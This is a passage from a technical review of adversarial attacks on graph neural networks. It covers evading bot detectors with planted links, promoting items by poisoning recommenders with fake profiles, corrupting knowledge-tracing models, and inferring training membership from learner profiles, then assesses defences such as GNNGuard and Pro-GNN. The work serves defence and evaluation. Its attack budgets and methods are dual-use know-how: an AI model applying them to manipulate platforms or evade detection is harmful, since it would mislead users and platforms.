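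Adding random links never lowered a detector's score by more than 6.2 points, so most of the large drops come from the choice of links. On MGTAB-Large, the attacked GAT fell to 72%, about what a detector would score by calling every account human (second column), so it may have been catching hardly any bots. On MGTAB, the GAT lost less than one point, but it was no better than such a detector even before the attack, so its score had almost no room to fall.

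GraphSAGE held up well on the two large graphs, where random links did slightly more damage than the attack. Yang and colleagues attribute this robustness to its sampling of neighbours, which can leave out the false links. But it lost 38.5 points on Cresci-15, where accounts have so few links that a handful of false ones can dominate any sample.

Simple bots did most of the damage on TwiBot-20, alone lowering the GAT's accuracy from 85.5% to 59.5%. Adding cyborgs lowered it to 54.4%, and adding imitated users lowered it by only another 0.3 points. Imitated users had a larger effect against the GCN on Cresci-15, where they lowered accuracy from 73.1% to 63.2%.

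The size of these effects is uncertain because the main tables use a single random seed. Yang and colleagues also tested the same attack in another experiment, which reports means and standard deviations. After the attack, the GAT scored 48.2% on Cresci-15 in the main table but 78.4% in the other experiment, while APPNP scored 77.1% on MGTAB in the main table but 52.2% in the other experiment.

### Pushing an item into recommendations

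An attacker who poisons a recommender usually wants it to show a particular item to more people. They create fake users who interact with that item and others, then wait for the platform to retrain the recommender. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) tested whether such an attack changes what real users see. It simulated LightGCN using MovieLens 1M, a public set of film ratings. LightGCN is a recommender that applies the GCN's weighted averaging to a graph of users and items but leaves out the weight matrices and ReLUs.

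Their main measure is the share of places in real users' recommendation lists that the promoted item takes up. They compare each attack with a run that has the same users, items and random seed but no attack:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{places taken by the target}}{\text{all places}}\bigg|_{\text{attack}} - \frac{\text{places taken by the target}}{\text{all places}}\bigg|_{\text{no attack}}$$

This avoids the problem with the detector studies, because an attack that does nothing has a lift of about zero.

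Li and colleagues promoted nine films, three each of low, medium and high popularity, with five random seeds per film. Lift was practically zero when fake profiles amounted to 15% or less, and averaged at most about 0.002 at 20%. At 25% it jumped to 0.034–0.036 for all three popularity levels and was positive in all 45 runs. At 30% it was slightly lower.

One film can appear only once in a list, so it can fill at most 0.1 of the places in a list of ten. If these lists had ten places, as in the study's main experiments, a lift of 0.035 means that the attack raised the share of lists containing the film by about 35 percentage points.

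Fake profiles that rated only the target film had almost no effect at any level. This fits how LightGCN works, because such profiles do not connect the film to anything else real users watch. Li and colleagues warn against treating 25% as a general threshold, since they tested only one way of building the profiles and one retraining schedule.

Simpler recommenders were easier to manipulate in their other simulations, which had 40 promoted items among 1,000. On a music dataset, coordinated accounts achieved a lift of 0.47 when the recommender ranked items by popularity, but close to zero when it recommended items at random. A recommender can therefore be vulnerable without a GNN, because any system that learns from activity can learn from fake activity.

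Attacks that optimise the fake profiles may need fewer of them. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing method of this kind, RevAdv, on MovieLens 1M. RevAdv computes the profiles using a surrogate model that does not use a graph, and the attacker does not know the real model. The profiles raised the rate at which five random films appeared in users' top ten by 32% on the surrogate, 22% on LightGCN and 18% on SGL. LightGCN and SGL are both graph-based recommenders.

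These gains are consistent with the near-zero lifts that Li and colleagues found. If a film appears in 1% of lists, a 22% increase brings that to 1.22%. With ten places per list, that is a lift of 0.0002, which would look like zero in *CoSimRec*. For an attacker promoting an obscure item, even a large percentage gain may mean very few extra viewers.

Xie and colleagues try to make the profiles work on more models. Their method, SharpAP, looks for the small change to the surrogate's weights that weakens the attack most, then optimises the profiles against that changed model. With $R_f$ for the fake profiles, $\theta^*$ for the weights of a surrogate trained on real and fake data together, and $\Delta$ for the change to those weights, it solves

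$$\min_{R_f}\; \max_{\|\Delta\| \le \epsilon}\; L_{\text{attack}}(\theta^* + \Delta),$$

where a lower loss means a more successful attack. They report that this improves transfer on three datasets. The reason it should help with a different architecture is less clear, because a small change to one model's weights does not turn it into another kind of model.

### What the simulated attackers could see and do

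All of these studies restrict what the attacker can change, which makes their attacks more realistic than those that can link any two nodes. They are less strict about what the attacker can see.

| Study | What the attacker sees | What they can change | Budget | Result without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Dou and colleagues | Whole graph, labels, architecture | Shares by controlled accounts | 350 or 3,000 shares | Overall error only |
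| Zhu and colleagues | Sharing records, texts, training labels | New shares and their text | One share per existing sharer | Reported for the targets |
| Wang, Qiao and colleagues | Public network and profiles, labels for a surrogate | One new account | One link | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues | All posts, profiles and links, some labels | Links from 200 accounts | About 2,100 to 9,300 links | Overall accuracy |
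| Li and colleagues | Which films are popular | Fake profiles | 5% to 30% | Matched run for every attack |
| Xie and colleagues | All real users' interactions | Fake profiles | A limited share of users | Reported for the targets |

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker can realistically see all users' interactions. Xie and colleagues argue that attackers can collect this data from public profiles and open interfaces. *Spattack* (2025), which studies recommenders trained without gathering users' data in one place, says that assuming such access is often unrealistic because the data may be private or scattered. Both can be right because access differs between platforms. Twitter shares were public when researchers collected these datasets, but an outsider usually cannot see what everyone on a shopping site has viewed or bought.

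The attackers in these studies also have labels, which a real attacker may lack. Fact-checkers publish their verdicts on articles, so an attacker could plausibly obtain the labels used in the fake-news studies. But a platform's decisions about which accounts are bots are mostly private.

The simulations also leave out the platform's response. The controlled accounts stay active throughout the detection experiments, and the detector is the only obstacle. On a live service, other checks might remove the accounts first, so the success rates don't measure the chance of getting past a real platform.

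### What the researchers recommend to defenders

Wang, Dou and colleagues advise platforms to monitor accounts with a good record as closely as obvious bots, because an attacker can use that record to make a false article look trustworthy. They also suggest checking the other activity of accounts that share an article, and using several different detectors, since none resisted every attack. They mention training against attacks, anomaly detection and more robust GNNs, but tested none of these measures.

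Yang and colleagues recommend looking for coordinated groups instead of judging accounts one by one, and their measurements support this. They stress that the attack hardly changed the distribution of degrees, but on Cresci-15 the largest connected group of accounts grew from 1,275 to 1,778. A platform that tracked which separate groups had suddenly become connected might have noticed the attack. They did not test this or any other defence, which they list as a limitation.

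Li and colleagues tested countermeasures in their simulated recommenders. They lowered the ranking of items with sudden popularity, synchronised activity, near-duplicate content or low credibility, and report that such changes can reduce the promoted items' exposure. However, the credibility penalty used a risk score that the simulation drew from different distributions for promoted and ordinary items. A real platform would have to estimate that score from the activity that the attacker is faking.

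## What is known about attacks on learning platforms?

No published attack appears to target a GNN that traces or diagnoses learners' knowledge or recommends courses. The closest experiments tested other kinds of model. In one, researchers added simulated guessing and hint abuse to the training data of three knowledge-tracing models. In another, researchers tried to use learners' profiles to work out whose records had been used to train a cognitive diagnosis model.

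Research on recommenders in general is the best guide to attacks on course recommendation. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes attackers who add counterfeit users. A false enrolment would affect a course recommender in much the same way as a false film rating affects LightGCN, so the results on film data may also apply to courses, but this would need to be tested on enrolment data. Essay scoring is mainly text classification, so attacks on text classifiers are more relevant to it than attacks on graphs.

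### Guessing and hint abuse

Pupils *game the system* when they exploit a tutoring program to get through exercises without learning. They may guess rapidly, try each option in turn, or request hints until the program reveals the answer. In *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated this behaviour as a poisoning attack. They altered 5%, 25% or 50% of the training data and tested the models on unaltered data.

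None of the three models is a GNN. The Additive Factors Model (AFM) is a regression that takes into account how often a learner has practised a skill. Deep Knowledge Tracing (DKT) is a neural network that reads the sequence of answers. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT) estimates the probability $L$ that a learner knows a skill, allowing for lucky guesses (probability $G$) and careless slips (probability $S$):

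$$P(\text{right answer}) = L(1-S) + (1-L)G$$

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) estimates the guess rate $G$ and the slip rate $S$ from everyone's answers, so false answers can affect honest learners even though BKT uses no graph. Suppose the probability $L$ that a learner knows a skill is 0.6, $S$ is 0.1 and $G$ is 0.2. A right answer raises $L$ to 0.54/0.62, or 0.87. If other learners copy so many answers from hints that the estimate of $G$ rises to 0.5, the same right answer raises $L$ only to 0.54/0.74, or 0.73.

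Liu and colleagues used two sets of mathematics data from American schools. Dataset A has 942,752 records from 1,709 pupils, and dataset B has 240,237 from only 59. They measured the change in AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

Simulated random errors lowered AUC the most, by 15.2% on average. The largest reported drop was 28.1%, for AFM on dataset B with half the data altered. A drop of that size would take an AUC of 0.70 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. Hint abuse lowered AUC by 1.8% on average on dataset A, and trying options in turn had almost no effect. A few AUCs rose slightly.

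The results also depended on how Liu and colleagues divided the data. DKT lost 23.8% on dataset A when the test pupils were chosen separately for each skill, and 18.2% when none of the test pupils appeared in the training data. The second arrangement is closer to training a model on one year's pupils and using it on the next year's.

The random-error simulation is only a rough imitation of guessing. It sets the response time to one second, but the models use only the pupil, the skill and whether the answer was right, so the response time cannot affect them. It is also unclear which answers the simulation changed. One description says that it flipped the recorded results, and another that it turned right answers into wrong ones. If $p$ is a pupil's chance of a right answer and the simulation changes a random share $\rho$ of records, the chance that the data records a right answer becomes

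$$(1-2\rho)\,p + \rho \quad \text{(flips both ways)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad (1-\rho)\,p \quad \text{(right to wrong only)}.$$

If half the records are changed and the flips go both ways, pupils whose chances of a correct answer were 0.8 and 0.4 both end up at 0.5. If the flips only turn correct answers into wrong ones, the pupils end up at 0.4 and 0.2, so the stronger pupil still ranks higher. The largest drops are therefore easier to explain if the flips went both ways.

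The second case also shows a limitation of AUC, which depends only on ranking. If a model halved every pupil's estimate, its AUC would stay the same, but a tutoring program that moves pupils on at an estimate of 0.8 would not move any of them on. A small change in AUC therefore does not mean the harm is small. Liu and colleagues leave the effect on mastery estimates and recommendations to future work.

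### Pupils, cheats and attackers

Liu and colleagues define poisoning as intended to corrupt a model, whereas a pupil who guesses usually just wants to finish. The pupil's answers may be as false as an attacker's, but an attacker can choose the exercises where a false answer has the most influence, while the pupil guesses on whatever comes next. An attacker can also push every answer in the same direction, whereas many pupils' guesses partly cancel out. Similarly, Mafi and colleagues found that random changes to node attributes did much less damage than changes that all pointed the same way.

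Some learners in open online courses cheat with several accounts, using one to find the right answers and another to submit them and earn the certificate. Researchers call such accounts *fake learners* and have studied how they distort statistics about learning. The cheaters' goal is the certificate, so any damage to a model is a side effect. In a graph of answers, the first account would have many wrong answers and the second would have right answers to the same exercises, so a model would treat one person as two learners, one weak and one strong.

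An attacker who wanted to damage a whole model would need to falsify a great many answers. In *Practical Evaluation of Deep Knowledge Tracing Models for use in Learning Platforms*, Miller-Vedam, Grimaldi and Wells evaluated such models for the online school Khan Academy on over 100 million interactions from more than 500,000 students. Falsifying 5% of those records, the smallest share that Liu and colleagues tested, would take about five million false answers. A class of 30 pupils who each gave 100 false answers would account for only 0.003% of the data, but they could still have a large effect on a new exercise that hardly anyone else had attempted.

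### How one false answer could reach another learner

In a graph-based model, a false answer can also change other learners' estimates through aggregation. The following example applies the formulas of Shao and colleagues to invented numbers, so it illustrates how their model works but is not a measured result. It also leaves out retraining.

Their model gives each learner and exercise a list of numbers. In each layer, it passes each learner's numbers to every exercise they have answered, and each exercise's numbers to every learner who has answered it. The model applies the GCN's weighting to right and wrong answers separately, so it divides the numbers it passes by $\sqrt{n_s n_e}$, where $n_s$ and $n_e$ count the answers of that kind for the learner and the exercise. A learner's final representation is the sum of their starting numbers and the results of all the layers.

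Suppose four learners have all correctly answered one exercise on adding fractions. Each learner has one number, which is 1.2 for Ravi, a strong learner, and 0.4 for Sofia and the two others. The exercise's number starts at 0. To estimate a learner's mastery or the exercise's difficulty, the model multiplies the learner's or exercise's final number by the concept's number, here 1, and applies the sigmoid function to get a value between 0 and 1. The table shows what happens in a two-layer model if Ravi deliberately gives a wrong answer instead.

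| | Ravi answers correctly | Ravi answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise's number | 2.4/√4 = 1.20 | 1.2/√1 + 1.2/√3 = 1.89 |
| Estimated difficulty | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Sofia's number | 0.4 + 1.20/√4 = 1.00 | 0.4 + 1.89/√3 = 1.49 |
| Sofia's estimated mastery | 0.73 | 0.82 |

Sofia's estimate rises even though her own answer hasn't changed. Ravi is the only one who got the exercise wrong, and he got no other exercise wrong, so the model divides his message by 1 instead of 2. If his number were −1.2, the same false answer would lower Sofia's estimate from 0.60 to 0.53. An attacker would therefore need an account with suitable numbers to move her estimate in a particular direction.

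The formulas also show that separating right and wrong answers does not fully isolate learners who gave opposite answers. The model counts the two kinds of answer separately, but each layer adds their messages together. Ravi's number reaches the exercise through his wrong answer in the first layer, then reaches Sofia through her right answer in the second.

False answers can affect more distant learners in a model with more layers. Shao and colleagues got their best results with four layers on ASSIST, a set of records from an online mathematics tutor. At that depth, Ravi's answer could affect the representation of a learner who had no exercises in common with him but shared one with Sofia. Each learner's representation also contributes to their estimates for every concept, so false answers about fractions could change Sofia's estimate for geometry.

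The effect on a typical exercise would be much smaller. If two learners both gave right answers, the weight of one learner's number in the other's, through that exercise, is

$$\frac{1}{n_e\sqrt{n_s n_{s'}}}.$$

ASSIST has about 15 answers per exercise and 107 per learner. If all answers count as the same kind, a new account with one answer would have a weight of about 0.006 in a typical learner's representation. Junyi, another dataset that Shao and colleagues used, has about 556 answers per exercise and 41 per learner, so the weight would be about 0.0003. An attacker would therefore have most influence through exercises that few people have tried, just as false shares had most influence on news articles that few people had shared.

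Other graph-based models would not spread the answer to Sofia in this way. *UKTF* (2024) describes a graph-based knowledge tracing model (GKT) whose nodes are concepts. The model keeps a separate state for each learner at every concept. When a learner answers a question about fractions, a GCN updates that learner's state for fractions and for neighbouring concepts. Ravi's false answer would change several of his own estimates, but it could affect Sofia only if the platform later trained the model on his data.

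### Models designed for unreliable answers

Shao and colleagues randomly flipped some recorded answers to test the component that drops unreliable answers from the graph. When they flipped 30% of the ASSIST answers, the component detected nearly 80% of the flipped ones. Detection became less reliable as they flipped more answers.

The paper does not report how many genuine answers the component flagged by mistake, so the component's usefulness is hard to judge. If it also flagged a fifth of the genuine answers, more than a third of the answers it flagged would be genuine. Adding the component raised the model's AUC on the ordinary ASSIST data from 0.752 to 0.760, but the scores varied between test runs by two to three times that increase.

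Random flips are also easier to detect than a planned attack. The component filters answers using the representations of the learner and the exercise, so it may well discard a single wrong answer from a strong learner like Ravi. An attacker could avoid this by using an account that had behaved like a weak learner from the start, since its deliberately wrong answers would look normal. Shao and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

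*Uncertainty-aware Knowledge Tracing* (2025) also addresses unreliable answers and reports strong robustness to aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness in the data. Its model is not a GNN, and robustness to random noise does not establish that the model would resist an attacker.

Researchers brought adversarial training to knowledge tracing several years earlier. Guo, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Knowledge Tracing via Adversarial Training*, used a recurrent neural network with attention, not a GNN. Their method, ATKT, represents each answer as a vector $e$ and looks for the small change $r$ that raises the training loss most:

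$$r' = \arg\max_{\|r\| \le \epsilon} L(e + r)$$

The model then trains on both the original and the altered vectors. The method uses the same idea as the gradient attacks on node attributes, but Guo and colleagues used it mainly to prevent overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it predicts new data worse. They had trained an earlier model on a small dataset and found that its error on held-out data began to rise after 20 rounds. They report that ATKT gave the best results at the time on four public datasets.

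ATKT's better predictions on ordinary data do not mean that it resists false answers. It is trained with small changes to the vectors that represent answers, but a learner can change only the answers themselves. ATKT builds each vector by joining a list of numbers for the skill and another for the result, with the skill first if the answer is right and the result first if it is wrong. A false answer therefore rearranges the whole vector, which is probably a much larger change than those used in training.

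### Using a profile to find out who was in the training data

Many learning platforms show learners a chart of their estimated mastery of each concept. *P-MIA* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these charts reveal whose records a cognitive diagnosis model was trained on. This is a form of membership inference.

The attacker trains a classifier on records from learners known to have been in or out of the diagnosis model's training data. For each record, the classifier receives the diagnosis model's predicted probability of a right answer, the actual result and the mastery values from the learner's profile. Hou and colleagues recovered the mastery values from images of radar charts with an average error of 0.01 to 0.03, using a standard edge-detection method, so the attacker does not need direct access to them.

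The attack targeted three neural networks, NeuralCD, KSCD and KaNCD, none of which is a GNN. The data came from three 20-question tests, two in high-school mathematics (Math1 and Math2) and one in subtracting fractions (FrcSub). The table shows the attack's AUC without and then with the profile, when a tenth of the learners served as the known members.

| Model | Math1 | Math2 | FrcSub |
|---|---|---|---|
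| NeuralCD | 0.76 → 1.00 | 0.69 → 1.00 | 0.79 → 1.00 |
| KSCD | 0.78 → 1.00 | 0.71 → 0.99 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
| KaNCD | 0.70 → 0.93 | 0.62 → 0.79 | 0.76 → 0.96 |

A stronger attack with a different kind of classifier reached an AUC of 0.95 against KSCD on Math1 using only the prediction and the answer, which makes the profile's contribution look smaller.

The near-perfect scores may also come from how Hou and colleagues set up the test. The non-members are learners who were not in the diagnosis model's training data. These models learn separate numbers for each learner, so a learner left out of training would normally have only the random numbers that training starts from. Hou and colleagues do not explain how the non-members got profiles. If those profiles were random, the classifier only had to tell random profiles from trained ones, which would be easy. A real platform would have no reason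 to show a learner a random profile.

The classifier may also have been tested on members whose records it was trained on. In the main text, Hou and colleagues say they used different records for training and testing, but in the appendix they describe using the same learners' records as the examples of members in both. If the appendix is right, the classifier could have scored well by remembering those profiles. An attacker could not rely on this to learn about a new person.

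Hou and colleagues also used the attack to test *machine unlearning*, which tries to remove a person's influence from a model without retraining it from scratch. They conclude that current methods give too little protection, but the results varied widely by model. In one version of the test, after unlearning with the SSD method, the attack still had an AUC above 0.99 against NeuralCD on all three datasets, while its AUC against KaNCD fell to between 0.49 and 0.67.

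Some AUCs fell well below 0.5, which Hou and colleagues describe as completely nullifying the attack. However, an attacker who realised that the classifier was usually wrong could reverse its answers. For KaNCD, this would turn one reported AUC of 0.17 into 0.83.

The attack has not been tested on a graph-based model, but there is some reason to try, because Shao and colleagues' GNN builds on KaNCD and produces the same kind of mastery estimates. It also mixes learners' data through shared exercises, so removing one person's influence would mean correcting other people's representations too.

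### Who would gain from an attack?

False answers can harm learners. Liu and colleagues describe how pupils who abuse hints can appear to have mastered a concept and then receive work that is too hard. Pupils who guess carelessly may appear weaker than they are and waste time on exercises they don't need. Once the platform retrains its model on the false data, predictions can also get worse for pupils who answered honestly. Liu and colleagues inferred these harms, rather than measuring them, from how tutoring programs use the models.

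The table compares these and other possible harms with the reasons someone might have to cause them.

| Who acts | What they gain | Possible harm | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil who guesses or abuses hints | Less work | Wrong placement, wasted practice | Mostly that pupil |
| A learner with several accounts | A certificate | Misleading certificates, distorted difficulty estimates | Employers and other learners |
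| A course seller with fake enrolments | More customers | Unsuitable recommendations | Learners looking for a course |
| Someone who wants to sabotage a platform | Damage to a rival, or revenge | Wrong estimates for many learners | Other learners and the platform |
| Someone who infers training membership | Evidence of how a platform used data | Exposed records | Learners in the training data |

Pupils have little incentive to attack a tutoring program that only chooses practice exercises. They don't gain much by making a classmate's next exercise too easy, and misleading the program about their own ability usually makes it less useful to them. The incentive is stronger if the program's estimate of ability also decides who passes a course or enters an advanced class. Pupils then have a direct reason to raise their own estimate, and may have a reason to lower other people's if places are limited.

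Membership inference can also have legitimate uses. Hou and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use it to check whether a platform follows privacy rules, or a learner could use it to look for evidence that a platform used their records without permission. A company might use it to find out whether a competitor had trained on its data. The harm to learners depends on what membership reveals. If a model was trained only on the records of pupils in a remedial programme, finding out that someone's records were used would reveal that they had attended it.

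## Which defences follow from the known weaknesses?

Most defences that change the GNN itself address one of three weaknesses: false links tend to join dissimilar nodes, one extreme neighbour can shift the average computed over a node's neighbours, and small changes to attributes can grow as they pass through the model's weights. Researchers usually tested these defences on citation graphs, against attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

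### Deleting links between unlike nodes

The simplest defence removes suspicious links before training. *GCN-Jaccard*, which comes from *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019), compares the two ends of every link by their Jaccard similarity. In the notation of *Are All Edges Necessary?* (2022), for attributes that are 0 or 1, this is

$$S_{u,v} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}},$$

where $M_{11}$ counts the words that both papers contain, and $M_{10}$ and $M_{01}$ count the words that only one contains. Two papers with 20 words each and one word in common have a similarity of 1/39, or 0.03. With five words in common, it is 5/35, or 0.14. The defence deletes every link below a threshold and trains an ordinary GCN on the rest.

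In one example from the 2019 study, an attacked paper's genuine neighbours all had a similarity above zero, and the attacker had added every link with a similarity of exactly zero. The filter also takes little computation, because it checks each link only once.

### Giving unlike neighbours less weight

A filter that runs once before training has to make an all-or-nothing decision from the raw attributes. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, instead adjust the weight of each neighbour in every layer, using the representations that the GNN has computed so far. For node $u$ with representation $h_u$ and $n$ neighbours of non-zero similarity, GNNGuard computes

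$$s_{uv} = \frac{h_u \cdot h_v}{\|h_u\|\,\|h_v\|}, \qquad \alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_w s_{uw}} \cdot \frac{n}{n+1}, \qquad \alpha_{uu} = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The first formula is the cosine similarity. The others give a fixed share of the weight to the node itself and divide the rest among its neighbours in proportion to their similarity.

The node in the averaging example scores +1, has three neighbours at +1 and gains a false one at −10. A plain average gives −1.2. If the genuine neighbours each have a similarity of 0.8 to the node and the false one has 0.1, weighting them in proportion to similarity gives each genuine neighbour 0.256 and the false one 0.032. The node itself keeps a weight of 0.2. The new score is 0.768 + 0.2 − 0.32, or about +0.65, so the prediction stays positive.

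GNNGuard also cuts a link completely if a small trained function of $\alpha_{uv}$ and $\alpha_{vu}$ falls below a threshold. To stop the graph from changing abruptly between layers, it blends each layer's weights with those of the layer before:

$$\omega^{k}_{uv} = \beta\,\omega^{k-1}_{uv} + (1-\beta)\,\hat\alpha^{k}_{uv}$$

Here $\hat\alpha$ is the weight after cutting and $\beta$ is learned. On a graph of computer-science papers, cutting links contributed more than blending. GNNGuard raised the accuracy of a GCN under attack from 23.5% to 42.5%. Accuracy was 35.0% without cutting and 40.5% without blending.

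Zhang and Zitnik tested the defence against Nettack, with a budget equal to each target's degree. The table gives the GCN's percentage accuracy on the targets. GCN-SVD is an earlier defence that keeps only the broadest patterns in the graph's links.

| Graph | No defence | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 25.0 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 70.5 |
| CiteSeer | 17.5 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 72.0 |
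| Computer-science papers | 23.5 | 30.5 | 37.0 | 42.5 |
| Proteins and diseases | 21.5 | 34.0 | 39.5 | 43.0 |

They conclude that GNNGuard restores accuracy to roughly its level without an attack, reported as 82.6% on Cora and 72.1% on CiteSeer. This comparison makes the defence look better than it is, because they chose 40 targets that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy on those targets should have started near 100%. Five runs on 40 targets would give multiples of 0.5%. The figures under attack all fit this pattern, but those without an attack do not, so they probably describe the whole test set.

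GNNGuard helped little against small Metattack attacks on Cora, but much more against larger ones. It raised accuracy from 77.1% to 77.6% when 5% of links were changed, and from 53.1% to 72.9% when 25% were changed. Zhang and Zitnik report comparable accuracy with and without the defence on clean graphs. GNNGuard's running time grows in proportion to the number of links.

### Learning a cleaner graph

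Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, treat the whole table of links as something to learn. Their method, Pro-GNN, starts from the attacked table $A$ and looks for a cleaner one, $S$, while it trains the GNN's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{S,\theta}\; \|A-S\|_F^2 + \alpha\|S\|_1 + \beta\|S\|_* + \gamma L_{\text{GNN}}(\theta, S) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\left\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2$$

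The first term keeps $S$ close to the observed links, and the fourth is the usual training loss. The other three favour properties expected of a clean graph. $\|S\|_1$ adds up the strengths of all links, so penalising it favours a *sparse* graph, one with few links. $\|S\|_*$ adds up the singular values of $S$, which measure the strength of the separate patterns that make up the table. Penalising it favours a *low-rank* graph, one built from few patterns, such as a handful of communities. The last term favours a *smooth* graph, in which linked nodes have similar attributes.

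A small example shows why low rank helps. Six accounts form two groups of three, and each account is linked to everyone in its group and, to keep the numbers simple, to itself. The table has two patterns, one per group, each with a singular value of 3. Adding one false link between the groups raises the number of patterns to four, with singular values of 3.41, 2.73, 0.73 and 0.59.

Pro-GNN subtracts a constant from every singular value and sets negative results to zero. With a constant of 0.8, the two weak patterns disappear. The false link drops from 1 to 0.45, while the genuine links within each group fall only to between 0.71 and 0.74. The step also creates faint new links of 0.18 around the false one. The sparsity term then subtracts a constant from every entry, and a constant of 0.2 would delete these faint links and reduce the false one to 0.25. In the full method, gradient steps for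 the other terms come first, and the cycle repeats throughout training.

The next table gives accuracy, in per cent, before and after Metattack changed 25% of the links. The last column is for a model that ignores links, so the attack does not affect it.

| Graph | Links changed | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD | Pro-GNN | No links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0% | 83.5 | 82.1 | 80.6 | 83.0 | 62.1 |
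| Cora | 25% | 47.5 | 60.8 | 52.1 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| CiteSeer | 0% | 72.0 | 72.1 | 70.7 | 73.3 | 63.8 |
| CiteSeer | 25% | 56.9 | 59.9 | 57.2 | 69.0 | 63.8 |
| PubMed | 0% | 87.2 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 87.3 | 84.1 |
| PubMed | 25% | 75.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 86.8 | 84.1 |

On clean graphs, GCN-Jaccard and Pro-GNN lose little accuracy, while GCN-SVD loses up to 3.8 points. Under the heavy attack, GCN-Jaccard was slightly less accurate on all three graphs than a model that ignores the links, and only Pro-GNN still gained accuracy from using them.

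In a separate attack on single nodes, Jin and colleagues chose targets with more than ten links and allowed at most five changes to each. The predicted labels of such nodes are the hardest to change, so this test gives little information about accounts with few links.

Pro-GNN's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. $S$ has an entry for every pair of nodes, or about 6 million entries for the version of Cora in this test and a trillion for a platform with a million accounts. Ai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of GNNs against Structural Attacks*, found that Pro-GNN trained on Cora at about a ninth of the speed of a GCN.

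### Two alternatives to similarity

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KCES*, object that similarity and low rank are rules of thumb with no direct connection to a model's errors. They score each link by how much its removal changes a measure of how hard the data are to learn. The measure is

$$\mathrm{GKC} = \frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1} y}{N},$$

where $H$ records how alike each pair of the $N$ nodes is after one round of aggregation, and $y$ holds provisional labels from K-means, a standard clustering method. The measure is high when nodes that look alike have different labels. For two nodes with 0.5 on the diagonal of $H$ and 0.4 elsewhere, it is 2.2 if their labels are the same (+1 and +1) and 20 if they are opposite (+1 and −1). KCES deletes a fixed share of links, starting with those whose removal changes the measure most, and then trains any GNN on what remains.

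Jia and colleagues report that KCES outperformed earlier defences on five datasets, including the photo-sharing network Flickr. Their theory gives weaker support for deleting high-scoring links than they suggest. They prove an upper limit on the test error after removing a link, but the limit rises with the link's score, so the guarantee is weakest for the links that KCES removes. The score is also an absolute value, so it does not distinguish links that make learning easier from those that make it harder. The case for the deletion rule therefore depends on the observation that attacks create more high-scoring links.

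KCES scores links without training a model, but the published procedure recomputes $H$ and its inverse for every link, which would be impractical on a platform unless there were a shortcut. The defender must also choose what share of links to delete without knowing whether anyone has attacked, and if no one has, every deleted link is genuine.

Ai and colleagues change the order in which a GNN learns from attributes and links, without altering the links themselves. They argue that an attacker chooses false links to do the most harm in combination with the attributes. In their first strategy, the GNN learns from attributes alone and then adjusts to the links. In the second, it takes in the links gradually. With 20% of Cora's links changed by Metattack, the two strategies raised a GCN's accuracy by 15.2% and 16.9%. Added to GCN-Jaccard, they raised accuracy from 75.2% to 80.0% and 81.2%. Both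 strategies add almost nothing to training time, which makes them more practical for a large platform than Pro-GNN.

These figures are hard to compare with those of other studies. GCN-Jaccard scored 75.2% in this experiment but 65.7% in the one by Jin and colleagues, against the same attack with the same share of Cora's links changed. That gap of almost ten points is larger than many of the improvements researchers report.

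### Forged attributes and low homophily

All defences that compare attributes assume that the attributes are true, which Jin and colleagues state as a condition of their problem. But on a social platform, attributes are often the easiest thing for an attacker to change.

GCN-Jaccard works only with low similarity thresholds, because genuine papers share few words. Jin and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.1. If a target and a fake node each have 20 words, they need to share only four to reach a similarity of 4/36, or 0.11, and pass the strictest of these filters. The attack in *GANI* (2022), which injects inconspicuous nodes, lowered GCN-Jaccard's accuracy on Cora from 83.6% to 78.4%, while five other attacks left it above 81%.

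GNNGuard has the same problem. In the worked example, if the false neighbour raises its similarity from 0.1 to 0.8, every weight becomes 0.2 and the score returns to −1.2, its value without the defence. A neighbour can resemble the target and still have an extreme score, because cosine similarity does not depend on a vector's length. Suppose the score is the second of two attributes. Accounts with attributes (3, 1) and (30, −10) have scores of +1 and −10, but their cosine similarity is 0.8. Limits on attribute values would prevent this particular trick.

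Lei and colleagues found that GNNGuard was among the best defences against changed links when a modern language model encoded the texts. But it was weak against rewritten texts, which make a node look unlike its genuine neighbours.

A strict Jaccard filter can also harm genuine users with little data. A newcomer with an empty profile shares no words with anyone, so the filter would remove all of their links.

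Where homophily is low, the filters remove useful evidence, such as links to real people that may help identify fake accounts. In a graph of learners and exercises, comparing the attributes of linked nodes may not make sense.

Zhang and Zitnik adapted GNNGuard to one kind of graph without homophily by comparing the nodes' positions in the graph instead of their attributes. They described each node's position by counting 73 kinds of small pattern, such as triangles and stars, in the links around it. On artificial graphs whose classes were defined by position, this raised a GCN's accuracy under attack from 38.5% to 71.5%. However, the defender must know in advance which kind of similarity matters, and an attacker who changes links also changes the patterns the defence counts.

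EvenNet, a GNN that ignores neighbours at odd distances, may suit some of these graphs better. In a graph with only learners and exercises, everything two steps from a learner is another learner, so EvenNet would at least compare learners with other learners. Ai and colleagues note that its computation grows linearly with the numbers of nodes and links. Whether EvenNet would help against false answers is untested.

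### Replacing the average

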